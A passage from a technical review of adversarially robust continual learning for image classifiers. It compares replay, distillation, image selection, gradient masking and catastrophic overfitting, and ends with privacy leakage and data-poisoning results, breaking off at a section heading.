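The proposed remedy for the faster forgetting is to adjust each class's logit according to its number of training images before computing the loss. In the earlier example, an attacked ship had logits of 3.0 for cat, 0.0 for dog, 2.0 for ship and −1.0 for truck. Suppose there are 100 stored images of each old class and 5,000 images of each new one. The ratio is 50, whose natural logarithm is 3.9, so the adjustment lowers the cat and dog logits by 3.9 relative to the others. (A tunable constant changes this further.)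 The probability of cat drops from 0.70 to 0.05, and the downward push on the cat logit shrinks by the same amount. For a stored photograph of a cat, the adjustment instead pushes the new classes' logits down harder.

This is a milder version of FLAIR's separated losses. It keeps some of the gradient on the old logits, so the loss still compares old classes with new ones.

For the second problem, Mi and colleagues choose which images to store by how easily attacks succeed on them. During ten-step PGD, they count the steps at which the network misclassifies each image, which adds no computation to the attack. They then draw the buffer at random from images with a count below five. This excludes images close to a class boundary, which they suspect the network has overfitted.

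The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for simple replay with two kinds of adversarial training.

| Dataset and stored images | PGD training | PGD training with both remedies | TRADES | TRADES with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 16.94 | 18.16 | 15.53 | 18.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 26.69 | 30.49 | 16.18 | 21.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 5.54 | 6.68 | 5.11 | 7.50 |
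| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 7.01 | 9.16 | 5.01 | 11.02 |

Using both remedies helped in every row but left a large gap to joint training. Most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the logits. With TRADES and 200 stored images, that alone raised accuracy under PGD from 15.72% to 18.58%, and also choosing the images raised it to 19.81%. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* report that choosing the images without adjusting the logits didn't help. They also report a much larger gain for a vision transformer with 200 stored images, from 17.71% to 30.24% under AutoAttack.

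The two research groups' results are comparable because their figures for simple replay on CIFAR-100 are similar. Cho and colleagues report 5.27% under AutoAttack with 500 images and 6.82% with 2,000, close to the 5.54% and 7.01% in the table. Memory-free FLAIR+, at 10.20%, therefore does better than the improved replay method with 500 stored images and slightly worse with 2,000. On CIFAR-10, FLAIR+ beats the improved method by two percentage points when that method stores 200 images and trails it by ten when it stores 5,120. Whether distillation matches replay depends a good deal on the size of the buffer.

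### Confusion between tasks

Mi and colleagues also tested each network with its choices limited to the classes of the task an image came from. This separates two kinds of failure under attack. A network may no longer tell a cat from a dog within the same task, or it may still do so but mistake both for ships, which belong to another task.

The TRADES network with 5,120 stored images and both remedies classified 69.25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD when given the task label, about five points below the 74.63% of a network jointly trained with PGD. Without the label, it classified 23.07% correctly, about 28 points below the jointly trained network's 50.93%.

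The theory of Lesort and colleagues predicts this result for methods that can't compare old and new classes, and the result suggests that replay with a limited buffer has a similar problem. A better penalty on the old-class outputs has limited value because even perfect preservation of the old distinctions would leave most of this gap.

The scores with task labels may be somewhat too high. For most of these networks, accuracy was slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which shouldn't happen if both attacks search for the right kind of mistake. If the attacks searched for mistakes among all ten classes, they would count turning a cat into a ship as a success, but that mistake wouldn't lower the score when the network could choose only between cat and dog.

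### Which images to keep

If only a few images can be stored, the choice of images might matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite intuition to Mi and colleagues: images near a class boundary are the easiest to attack, so a network that forgets the boundary loses its robustness first.

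They built on iCaRL, replacing its clean images with attacked ones in both the classification loss and the distillation loss, and kept a buffer of 2,000 images. Storing boundary images in that buffer lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.71% to 10.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.99% to 6.51% on CIFAR-100, which they split into five tasks of 20 classes for this experiment. This supports Mi and colleagues' choice of safer images.

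Task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA) keeps ordinary images in the buffer and, during training, creates images on the boundary between old and new classes. It takes a stored image and a new image that the network both misclassified under attack in the previous epoch, and blends them with a weight between 0.45 and 0.55. It blends their labels in the same proportions. If a stored cat and a new ship each contribute half, the network is trained to give cat and ship equal probability, even when an attack alters the blend.

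| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, no adversarial training | 67.17% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36% | 36.83% | 16.71% | 9.99% |
| The same with ordinary mixup | 46.96% | 33.11% | 20.36% | 10.03% |
| The same with TABA | 65.97% | 38.41% | 19.74% | 11.21% |

TABA raised AutoAttack accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and about one on CIFAR-100. Ordinary mixup did slightly better than TABA under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower. The results were similar when the number of classes per task varied between 5 and 45.

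The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to interpret because accuracy under AutoAttack was about half the accuracy under PGD. This gap is far larger than usual for adversarially trained networks and suggests that the networks resisted PGD partly through gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples.

Cho and colleagues also couldn't reproduce TABA's advantage. No code was published, so they wrote their own version, which reached 18.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with equal blending. It reached 24.18% with the blending weight set to zero, which removes the stored image from the blend. Their version of iCaRL with adversarial training scored 25.87%, nine points more than Bai and colleagues reported. Differences in how the two groups trained this baseline thus changed its accuracy by three times the gain claimed for TABA.

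*Robustness-Preserving Lifelong Learning via Dataset Condensation* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes a third approach to selection, looking for the subset that would best replace the full data without assuming where the best images lie. The method selects real images, although condensation often means synthesising new ones. The search favours subsets that, when used to train a network, give the lowest loss on all the task's images. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each image an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and keeps the 100 highest-weighted images in each class.

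The method then distills from the old model on clean and attacked versions of these stored images, and computes the adversarial classification loss on the new images. It combines replay with distillation by reusing old inputs with the old model's outputs as targets.

After five CIFAR-10 tasks, average accuracy under PGD was 63.7% with the chosen images and 60.7% with a random selection of the same size. With smaller buffers, the advantage over an existing selection method grew from about two points to three. These averages aren't comparable with the other results, since they are higher than the joint training figure from Mi and colleagues, which suggests that the scoring was easier. The experiment also didn't include AutoAttack. Still, it suggests that careful selection adds only a few points, less than FLAIR+ gained from having a buffer.

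### Borrowed images

A defender who can't store many old images may be able to find similar ones elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, keep a few old images per class as anchors (100 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100). When a new task arrives, they search a public collection of unlabelled photographs for those with features closest to the anchors'. With one stored picture of a horse, they might find thousands of other horse pictures.

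The borrowed images need no labels, because the old model supplies the targets. To preserve robustness, the method attacks each borrowed image and trains the new model's outputs or features on the attacked image to match the old model's on the clean one. A penalty taken from TRADES also keeps the new model's predictions stable under attack. The method computes the classification loss on the stored and new images, using two classifiers. One trains on equal numbers of images per class and the other on a random sample, so that the many new images don't overwhelm the few old ones.

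Without adversarial training, output distillation on borrowed images raised average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.39% to 74.37%. Combining the two classifiers raised it to 77.02%, compared with 92.90% for joint training. With adversarial training, matching features on borrowed images preserved more accuracy than matching outputs, by 12.13 points on clean images and 4.3 points under PGD. The most robust version matched features under attack and used the TRADES penalty and both classifiers. Chen and colleagues measured robustness with PGD but not AutoAttack.

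By default, the method borrows 5,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, as many as the original training sets contain. The borrowed images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners withdrew in 2020. The creators of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 drew their photographs from the same collection, so unless someone removed the overlap, a search could have returned images the defender was supposed to have lost. However, the method worked about as well with images from ImageNet, so overlap is unlikely to explain much of its success.

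This approach needs public images that resemble the old classes. Such images are easy to find for horses and ships but may be impossible to find for medical scans or a company's own products, where privacy restrictions are also most likely. The approach also needs memory to store the anchors. Because the search compares features, a defender could in principle keep only the anchors' feature vectors and delete the images.

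### Storing directions

Gradient projection protects old classes without stored images or distillation. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a change to the weights leaves the output for an old input unchanged when each row of the change is at right angles to that input. The defender records the main directions in which each layer's old inputs vary, discards the images, and later removes from every weight update the part that lies along those directions.

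Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and its old inputs all lie along (1, 0). If the new task calls for a weight change of (0.3, 0.4), projection reduces it to (0, 0.4). The output for an old input of (2, 0) doesn't change. But if an attack on the old image turns that input into (2, 0.5), the output shifts by 0.2. Preserving robustness therefore requires recording the input directions of attacked images as well as clean ones. Attacks can move the inputs in many directions, so this probably leaves fewer directions for learning new classes.

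Even perfect projection would only preserve the old outputs, so it leads to the same confusion between tasks as distillation on new images.

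## Ablations and tests with stronger attacks

FLAIR and AIR each combine several components, only some of which use the old model's outputs. To find out which components matter, researchers run ablations, retraining the network with some components removed. The results can be misleading if researchers measure robustness with PGD, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Old outputs and augmentation in FLAIR

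Cho and colleagues ran their ablation on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, with no stored images.

| Components | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated losses, no distillation | 22.55% | 9.23% | −53.34 |
| Separated losses with distillation | 40.24% | 15.84% | −28.41 |
| Flatness penalty only | 41.16% | 16.24% | −31.21 |
| Distillation and flatness penalty (FLAIR) | 43.64% | 17.02% | −22.09 |
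| Augmentation only | 19.02% | 16.38% | −72.00 |
| Distillation and augmentation | 40.23% | 18.07% | −33.79 |
| Flatness penalty and augmentation | 43.92% | 19.66% | −25.21 |
| All three (FLAIR+) | 44.22% | 20.46% | −24.66 |

Separating the losses without distillation gave 9.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the 16.27% from training with no protection. Nothing then constrains the old-class logits, so they can drift and exceed the correct class's logit. Adding distillation raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 15.84% and nearly doubled clean accuracy.

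The flatness penalty also uses the old model's outputs, and on its own it did about as well as distillation. The two together reached only 17.02%, so they seem to have largely the same effect. The penalty's 1.2-point gain over distillation alone is probably real, because FLAIR's accuracy stayed between 16.88% and 17.31% over four runs.

Cho and colleagues don't say which classification loss they used when they tested the flatness penalty alone. If it was the ordinary loss over all classes, the network remembered the old classes without separated losses, and the conflict over the old-class logits matters less than they suggest.

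Augmentation uses no old outputs. It added 3.4 points to FLAIR but only 0.1 points to unprotected training, which still forgot the first eight classes. It hardly changed FLAIR's clean accuracy. The old outputs therefore seem to preserve the old classes, while augmentation makes the network harder to attack on the classes it still recognises.

On SVHN, augmentation added 11 points to FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the old model's outputs had added to unprotected training. Cho and colleagues tested the augmentation on other methods only with a buffer, and its effect varied. On CIFAR-100, it raised R-iCaRL's accuracy by more than five points and lowered I-AdaAD's by more than two.

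Giving the old model clean rather than attacked images made little difference on CIFAR-10. R-LwF-MC, which distills on clean images, scored about a point lower under AutoAttack than the variant with separated losses and distillation on attacked images.

### Whether flatness explains the robustness

Cho and colleagues' main measure of lost flatness is gradient forgetting:

$$GF = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big[\lVert \nabla f_T(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\rVert_2\big]$$

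Here fᵢ is the network just after task i, f_T is the final network, and Dᵢ is the test data for task i. Hessian forgetting applies the same measure to curvature.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Gradient forgetting | Hessian forgetting | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no protection | 1.641 | 2.184 | 16.27% |
| I-AdaAD | 1.827 | 2.114 | 16.17% |
| R-LwF-MC | 0.994 | 1.204 | 14.77% |
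| FLAIR without the flatness penalty | 0.964 | 1.139 | 15.84% |
| FLAIR | 0.582 | 0.665 | 17.02% |
| FLAIR+ | 0.557 | 0.657 | 20.46% |

Cho and colleagues' penalty reduces gradient forgetting as intended, but ordinary distillation with separated losses accounts for most of the reduction. On CIFAR-100, this distillation cut gradient forgetting from 1.832 to 0.561, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.492.

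Robustness doesn't follow these measures closely. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced gradient forgetting by 40% and gained 1.2 points under AutoAttack, while augmentation barely changed gradient forgetting and gained 3.4 points. The measures also record any change in the gradient, so a network that became flatter would score as having forgotten. A network that still gives old images the same outputs will also tend to have similar gradients around them, so low gradient forgetting may be a sign of less forgetting rather than its cause.

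### AIR's ablation and feature plots

Zhou and Hua ran AIR's ablation on CIFAR-10 with the harder attack, PGD, first. They report that isotropic and anisotropic replay each improved accuracy under PGD, and that the regulariser improved accuracy under both attacks. AIR lost some accuracy on the new attack, a small loss that they consider acceptable given the accuracy it preserved.

This ablation doesn't separate the effect of the old model's outputs from that of the altered images, because each kind of replay introduces both. The regulariser compares the new model only with itself, so some of AIR's benefit may not depend on the old model. A useful control would train on the same noisy and blended images with their true labels, without the old model.

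Zhou and Hua also use t-SNE to explain the forgetting. This technique plots each image's features as a point on a plane, keeping similar images close together where possible. In their plots, FGSM and PGD images of the same class form separate clusters in a plainly trained network but share one cluster with AIR. They infer that plain training forgets because it builds new clusters for the new attack.

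A t-SNE plot can't establish this. It mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the gaps between clusters may not match distances in the network, and different settings can produce different pictures. The separate clusters could also result from forgetting. If a network now misclassifies PGD images of dogs as cats, their features probably differ from those of the dogs it classifies correctly. A shared cluster also doesn't show that its images lie far from a class boundary, as robustness requires. Measuring distances between the original features before and after the second stage of training would be more informative.

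### Two results on noise

Dai and colleagues tried random noise as a cheaper substitute for ALR. Instead of searching for the most damaging change to an image, they add noise r and penalise the resulting change in the logits:

$$R_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h(x_i + r_i) - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

The table shows the effect of applying each penalty during a CIFAR-10 network's initial training against an ℓ∞ attack. The union covers twelve attacks, eleven of which were not used in training.

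| Penalty in initial training | ℓ∞ (used in training) | StAdv | Union of twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.98% | 6.34% | 1.31% |
| ALR | 51.47% | 19.50% | 5.52% |
| Uniform noise | 40.59% | 42.25% | 8.36% |
| Gaussian noise | 46.12% | 34.57% | 6.28% |

Noise raised accuracy against unfamiliar attacks but lowered it by 5 to 10 points against the attack used in training. Only the loss in accuracy remained during fine-tuning. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette networks on 144 pairings of attacks, uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many of the pairings, and Gaussian noise was generally harmful too. Both attacks in each union were also used in training, and noise tends to lower accuracy against training attacks.

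AIR also relies on noisy images during later training, and Zhou and Hua report that they help. Several differences could reconcile the two results:

- **What the penalty compares.** Dai and colleagues' noise penalty, like ALR, compares the current network only with itself. AIR makes the new model match the old model's output on the noisy image, which carries information about what the old model learned.
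- **Replay.** Dai and colleagues also reran the earlier attack, so there was less forgetting for noise to prevent. Zhou and Hua compared AIR with training that had no replay.
- **The amount of noise.** The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the usual ℓ∞ limit. The uniform noise ranged up to 2, which is twice the full pixel range if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Zhou and Hua don't give the strength of theirs.
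- **The attacks.** Many of the 144 pairings combine quite different attacks, such as a spatial distortion and simulated snow. AIR's ablation used attacks with similar effects.

The first difference is probably the most important, since it determines whether the noisy images carry any memory. Neither group isolated its effect. Adding AIR's noisy distillation to Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning, with and without replay, would isolate it.

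### Why PGD alone can flatter a defence

PGD relies entirely on gradients, so gradient obfuscation can hide adversarial examples from it that nevertheless exist.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than any other, and someone multiplies all its logits by 100. The predictions don't change, so every adversarial example that worked before still works. But the lead is now 200, and each wrong class has a probability of at most about e⁻²⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. PGD then leaves the image where it started, and the network appears robust.

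AutoAttack guards against this with a version of PGD whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. This caution is justified because many published defences have failed against stronger attacks, as Wong, Rice and Kolter note in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

FLAIR shows little sign of obfuscation on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 1.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The gap was larger for FLAIR+ on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by a quarter, from 13.60% under PGD to 10.20% under AutoAttack.

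### AIR under AutoAttack

Most of AIR's results use FGSM and PGD, but Zhou and Hua also tested some CIFAR-10 networks on attacks outside the training sequence, including SSAH, which alters fine detail in the image. The PGD column comes from their main experiments.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Visible patch | SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD then FGSM, plain | 17.14% | 0.17% | 11.48% | 13.58% |
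| PGD then FGSM, AIR | 43.00% | 29.33% | 44.90% | 32.76% |
| PGD then clean images, plain | 15.19% | 0.08% | 23.58% | 10.30% |
| PGD then clean images, AIR | 41.21% | 29.28% | 45.88% | 33.52% |
| PGD only | not given | 34.71% | 44.27% | 36.31% |

AIR kept about 84% of the AutoAttack accuracy of training on PGD alone, while plain training kept almost none. The plainly trained networks' 15% to 17% accuracy under PGD therefore did not reflect real robustness. This also explains why plain training on clean images seemed to preserve a surprising amount of robustness.

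AIR's accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its PGD figures overstate its robustness too. Zhou and Hua didn't run AutoAttack on joint training, so it's unclear whether AIR would still match joint training under that attack.

The 34.71% that they treat as an upper bound is also low. Dai and colleagues' unregularised network, a similar design trained on PGD with the same limit, scored 50.98% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Some of the difference may come from robust overfitting, which *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes as a tendency of adversarial training to overfit in a way that reduces robustness on test images. Dai and colleagues limited this by keeping the best epoch.

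These later tests measure something different from the sequences in which AutoAttack is a task. For those sequences, Zhou and Hua used fixed images made on a separate network. Even a network given plain training on PGD and then on those images classified 74.51% of them correctly, compared with 75.20% for AIR. Zhou and Hua don't say how they generated the images for the later tests, but scores as low as 0.17% almost certainly mean they attacked each network directly.

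### Catastrophic overfitting as a rival explanation

The collapse to 0.17% may come from FGSM training itself rather than from forgetting in the usual sense. FGSM training can suddenly destroy a model's resistance to PGD, an effect Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM jumped while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

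Wong and colleagues suggest that it happens because ordinary FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full limit, so the network never trains on smaller changes. They found that starting each attack from a random point within the limit can prevent it. Their networks, smaller than Zhou and Hua's, faced 50-step PGD with ten random restarts:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
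|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step doubled to 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Several of Zhou and Hua's results for plain training fit this pattern. After training on PGD and then FGSM, the MNIST network scored 96.96% under FGSM and 2.56% under PGD, and the Tiny-ImageNet network scored 30.04% and 3.18%. The CIFAR-10 network also did well under FGSM, though it collapsed under AutoAttack.

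AIR includes something close to the known remedy for overfitting to FGSM's examples, which is to add noise to the images. Wong and colleagues add it before the FGSM step, to the images used for classification, whereas AIR adds it after the attack, to the images used for distillation. But AIR's regulariser then pushes the network to give similar outputs on the attacked and noisy images, which could also discourage this overfitting.

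AIR compares poorly with the FGSM training of Wong and colleagues, which used a random start and reached 44.01% under PGD from scratch, without training on PGD. AIR reached 43.00% after training on both attacks, with a larger network and probably a weaker test. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a defender might have kept as much resistance to PGD by using a better form of FGSM training. Freezing the features also prevented the collapse, and reached 42.51% under PGD without noise or the old model's outputs.

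Two results don't fit the rival explanation. On CIFAR-100, plain training on PGD and then FGSM nearly matched joint training under PGD, so it didn't collapse. The best evidence that AIR prevents real forgetting comes from the networks that trained on PGD and then on clean images, because they never saw FGSM. Plain training still fell to 0.08% under AutoAttack, while AIR kept 29.28%. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, so the robust old model's outputs probably account for much of the difference.

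To test how much of AIR's advantage comes from avoiding catastrophic overfitting when FGSM comes second, an experimenter could repeat that sequence with random-start FGSM and no old model. If accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 30%, most of the advantage there would come from avoiding the overfitting. A second version could use the remedy in *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021), which sets the smallest gradient values to zero before computing the attack instead of adding noise. Recording accuracy under PGD after every epoch would also help, since catastrophic overfitting appears as a sudden drop. The random-start control would work only at moderate perturbation limits, because noise no longer prevents catastrophic overfitting at larger ones, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*.

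### Model selection, tuning and repeated runs

Choosing when to stop training can matter as much as the method. Wong and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% with early stopping, based on PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images. Zhou and Hua don't say which attacks or images a defender should use to pick the best version of AIR during training, or whether they also picked the best version for plain training.

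Cho and colleagues tried the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for each method's settings and reported the best results. They don't mention separate validation images. If they chose the settings by test accuracy, the scores are somewhat too high, and FLAIR would benefit more than R-LwF because it has 25 possible combinations instead of five. They also list settings for some competing methods that aren't among those values, such as 6 for TRADES and 0.3 for R-DER, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tuned those methods. FLAIR wasn't very sensitive to its settings in a test with 2,000 stored images.

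The four repeated runs of FLAIR and FLAIR+ cover only CIFAR-10 without a buffer, and Cho and colleagues report none for the competing methods. Repeated runs would be even more useful for AIR, whose performance fluctuates during training.

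## Measured costs, privacy and exposure to poisoning

Storing 2,000 images raised FLAIR+'s accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 to 13 points, so a defender needs a good reason to store none. The usual reasons are storage, training time and privacy. Only privacy is convincing for the datasets in these experiments, and deleting old images only partly protects it.

### Storage

An uncompressed CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, at one byte per value. A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, which take four bytes each at 32-bit precision.

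$$\begin{aligned}
\text{2,000 images:}\quad & 2{,}000 \times 32 \times 32 \times 3 \approx 6.1\ \text{MB}\\
\text{old model:}\quad & 11.2\ \text{million} \times 4 \approx 45\ \text{MB}
\end{aligned}$$

The old model takes up as much storage as about 14,600 images. The wide residual network that Dai and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has about 36.5 million weights, or 146 MB, nearly as much as the whole CIFAR-10 training set at 154 MB. But a ResNet-32, which is far smaller than a ResNet-18 despite the higher number in its name, takes up only about 2 MB.

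However, distillation needs the old model only during training. The defender copies the deployed model at the start of an update and can delete the copy at the end, but must keep a replay buffer between updates. Distillation therefore adds no long-term storage, though for CIFAR images this saves only 6 MB compared with replay.

The saving grows with the size of the images. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, 2,000 uncompressed images take about 300 MB. Compressed to a tenth of that, they would again take less space than the ResNet-18. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes about 157 MB, and 2,000 of them would take over 300 GB. Storage could be an obstacle with such scans, particularly when training on a small device.

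### Training time

When attacks arrive in sequence, replay reruns the old ones on images the defender still has, so it takes computation but no extra storage. Ten-step PGD, for example, needs ten forward and backward passes through the network for every batch.

Dai and colleagues timed their CIFAR-10 runs, and the table gives the hours for each ten-epoch update. The last column also includes the initial training time, which was 8.68 hours without ALR and 17.17 with it.

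| Fine-tuning rule | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.78 | 1.57 | 3.11 | 16.14 |
| Sampled replay | 2.40 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 15.69 |
| Worst-case replay | 4.00 | 5.62 | 8.45 | 26.75 |
| No replay, with ALR | 4.24 | 2.26 | 4.24 | 27.91 |
| Sampled replay, with ALR | 3.47 | 2.87 | 3.35 | 26.86 |

For the fourth attack, Recolor, the update with ALR took 4.24 hours without replay and 3.35 hours with sampled replay. Replay was faster because it still trained on only one attack per batch, and some of the old attacks are faster to compute than Recolor. When the new attack was ℓ∞, which is quick to compute, replay was slower.

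Zhou and Hua object that replay makes each update longer as attacks accumulate. This applies to the worst-case rule, which runs every known attack on every image. Its updates took 4.00, then 5.62, then 8.45 hours, and each increase was close to the time needed to train on the added attack alone. With sampled replay, every update took about the same time. Over the whole run, worst-case replay without ALR took as long as sampled replay with it, and the two ended with similar union accuracy.

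Training from scratch on all four attacks took 61.09 hours with the worst-case rule and 51.55 hours with the loss averaged over the attacks. Sequential training with ALR and sampled replay took 26.86 hours, less than half as long as the worst-case rule. But training from scratch with one random attack per batch took only 13.15 hours, so the choice of rule affects training time more than whether the attacks arrive in sequence. The times for training from scratch cover only the epochs up to the best one, while the fine-tuning times cover all ten epochs.

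When a deployed model is vulnerable to a new attack, the time the next update takes matters more to the defender than the total time for all updates. The fourth update took 3.35 hours with sampled replay and ALR, compared with 13.15 hours for the fastest retraining from scratch.

None of these runs used distillation, but it should add only a modest amount of computation. FLAIR adds two forward passes through the old model and one forward and backward pass of the clean images through the new one. PGD training already needs eleven forward and backward passes, so this is perhaps 15% to 20% more computation. Replay in a class sequence adds about as much. Each CIFAR-10 task has 10,000 new images, so also training on 2,000 stored ones in every epoch adds 20%. Model inversion can be much slower than either, because making each synthetic image takes many passes through the whole network.

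### What a model reveals about its training images

A defender who deletes the old images still has a model trained on them, and that model can be attacked through membership inference. In this attack, someone who already has an image tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If the training set came from a hospital, for example, membership shows that a person was a patient there.

Adversarial training seems to make such attacks easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested models trained with six defences and measured the attacker's advantage. This is twice the difference between the attacker's accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing, so an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 50%. Compared with undefended models, robust training multiplied the advantage by up to 3.5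 on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on Yale Face, a set of face photographs.

Adversarial training is thought to reveal more about which images a network was trained on because it keeps predictions stable around those images, and this stability carries over only partly to others. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 99% of its training images and 87% of test images correctly, a gap of 12 percentage points. An undefended network scored 100% and 95%, a gap of 5 points. The wider gap makes training images easier to recognise by their low loss.

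Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used a stronger attack, LiRA, on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. LiRA compares the target model's confidence on an image with that of many similar models, some trained on the image and some not. Luo and Li trained 128 models for each method, each on about half of the 60,000 CIFAR images. They counted how many training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the images not used in training.

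| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 20.29% | 67.23% |
| PGD training with DeMem | 12.39% | 64.65% |
| TRADES | 12.07% | 52.60% |
| TRADES with DeMem | 8.47% | 47.80% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack therefore identified about 20,000 of the 30,000 training images, with about 30 false alarms. Luo and Li give no figures for undefended networks, so their results don't show how much of the leakage comes from adversarial training. Their remedy, DeMem, penalises large differences in loss between the images in a batch. It helped more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

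Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training image by adding noise to the weight updates. Even a small amount of this noise cut the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 81.34% to 38.64% and its robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%.

The leakage figures may exaggerate the practical risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is much less precise on models that don't overfit, and when few of the candidate images were in the training set. If only one candidate in a thousand was, about 40% of the images the attack flagged would be real members at the CIFAR-100 rates above, and about 17% at the CIFAR-10 rates. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, though, so the lower precision reported for models that don't overfit may not apply to them.

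According to *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), membership inference and training data extraction both work better when an attacker can see every version of a repeatedly updated model. A company that sends each update to its customers gives them this access, whether or not it keeps a replay buffer. Distillation might increase the risk, since a penalty that prevents forgetting could also preserve traces of individual images.

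Inversion doesn't require the attacker to have a candidate image. It usually produces an image typical of a class, not a particular photograph. That may be harmless if the class is "horse", but in a face-recognition network each class is a person, so the image may resemble that person. The same concern applies to stored class averages. Tong and colleagues argue that the layer means and standard deviations they store are too compressed to identify anyone. This is plausible for statistics computed over thousands of varied images, but less so for the average features of one person's photographs.

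Deleting the images means that nobody can steal exact copies by breaking into the server or later use them for another purpose. But it doesn't make the training set anonymous, because the model may still reveal who was in it. With replay, a leaked buffer exposes the stored images completely. The model can also reveal training images, perhaps the stored ones most of all, since it trains on them repeatedly.

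### Poisoning learners that store nothing

A defender also has to consider poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training to damage the model. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker corrupts the images, for example by blurring them, but leaves the labels correct.

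The experiment split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and poisoned the third by blurring one or both of its classes. The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, for Learning without Forgetting and for simple replay with 2,000 stored images.

| Method and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, one class blurred | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
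| Distillation, both classes blurred | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Replay, one class blurred | −0.1 | about −40 | +0.5 | −7.8 |
| Replay, both classes blurred | +0.8 | −74.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |

With distillation, one poisoned task damaged the rest of the sequence. Blurring only one of the task's two classes did more harm than blurring both, probably because the network learned to tell them apart by blur instead of content. Making the distillation penalty ten times stronger reduced the harm to later tasks but increased it for earlier ones.

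Replay confined the damage to the poisoned task but lost far more accuracy on that task. When both classes were blurred, the network classified none of the task's clean test images correctly. It had presumably learned that sharp images belong to the other tasks, since all the stored images were sharp. Replay did better than distillation against one version of the attack and worse against the other.

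Pawlak and colleagues point out that the comparison favours replay by guaranteeing a clean buffer. If the attacker had supplied an earlier task, the buffer could contain poisoned images and the network would keep training on them. The attack worked well only when the attacker corrupted nearly every image in the chosen classes.

The proposed defence is to save the model before each task, measure how much training changes its internal activations, and restore the saved version if the change looks abnormal. With one threshold, this caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted every class in a task and 60% of those that corrupted half of them. A learner that distills from its old model already has the saved copy this defence needs.

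Substitutes for old data can also be attacked. Pawlak and colleagues describe an earlier attack on generative replay that hides a pattern in the training images to change their labels. The generator doesn't reproduce the pattern, so the classifier's labels for those images change when it later trains on generated images.

### Poisoning replay

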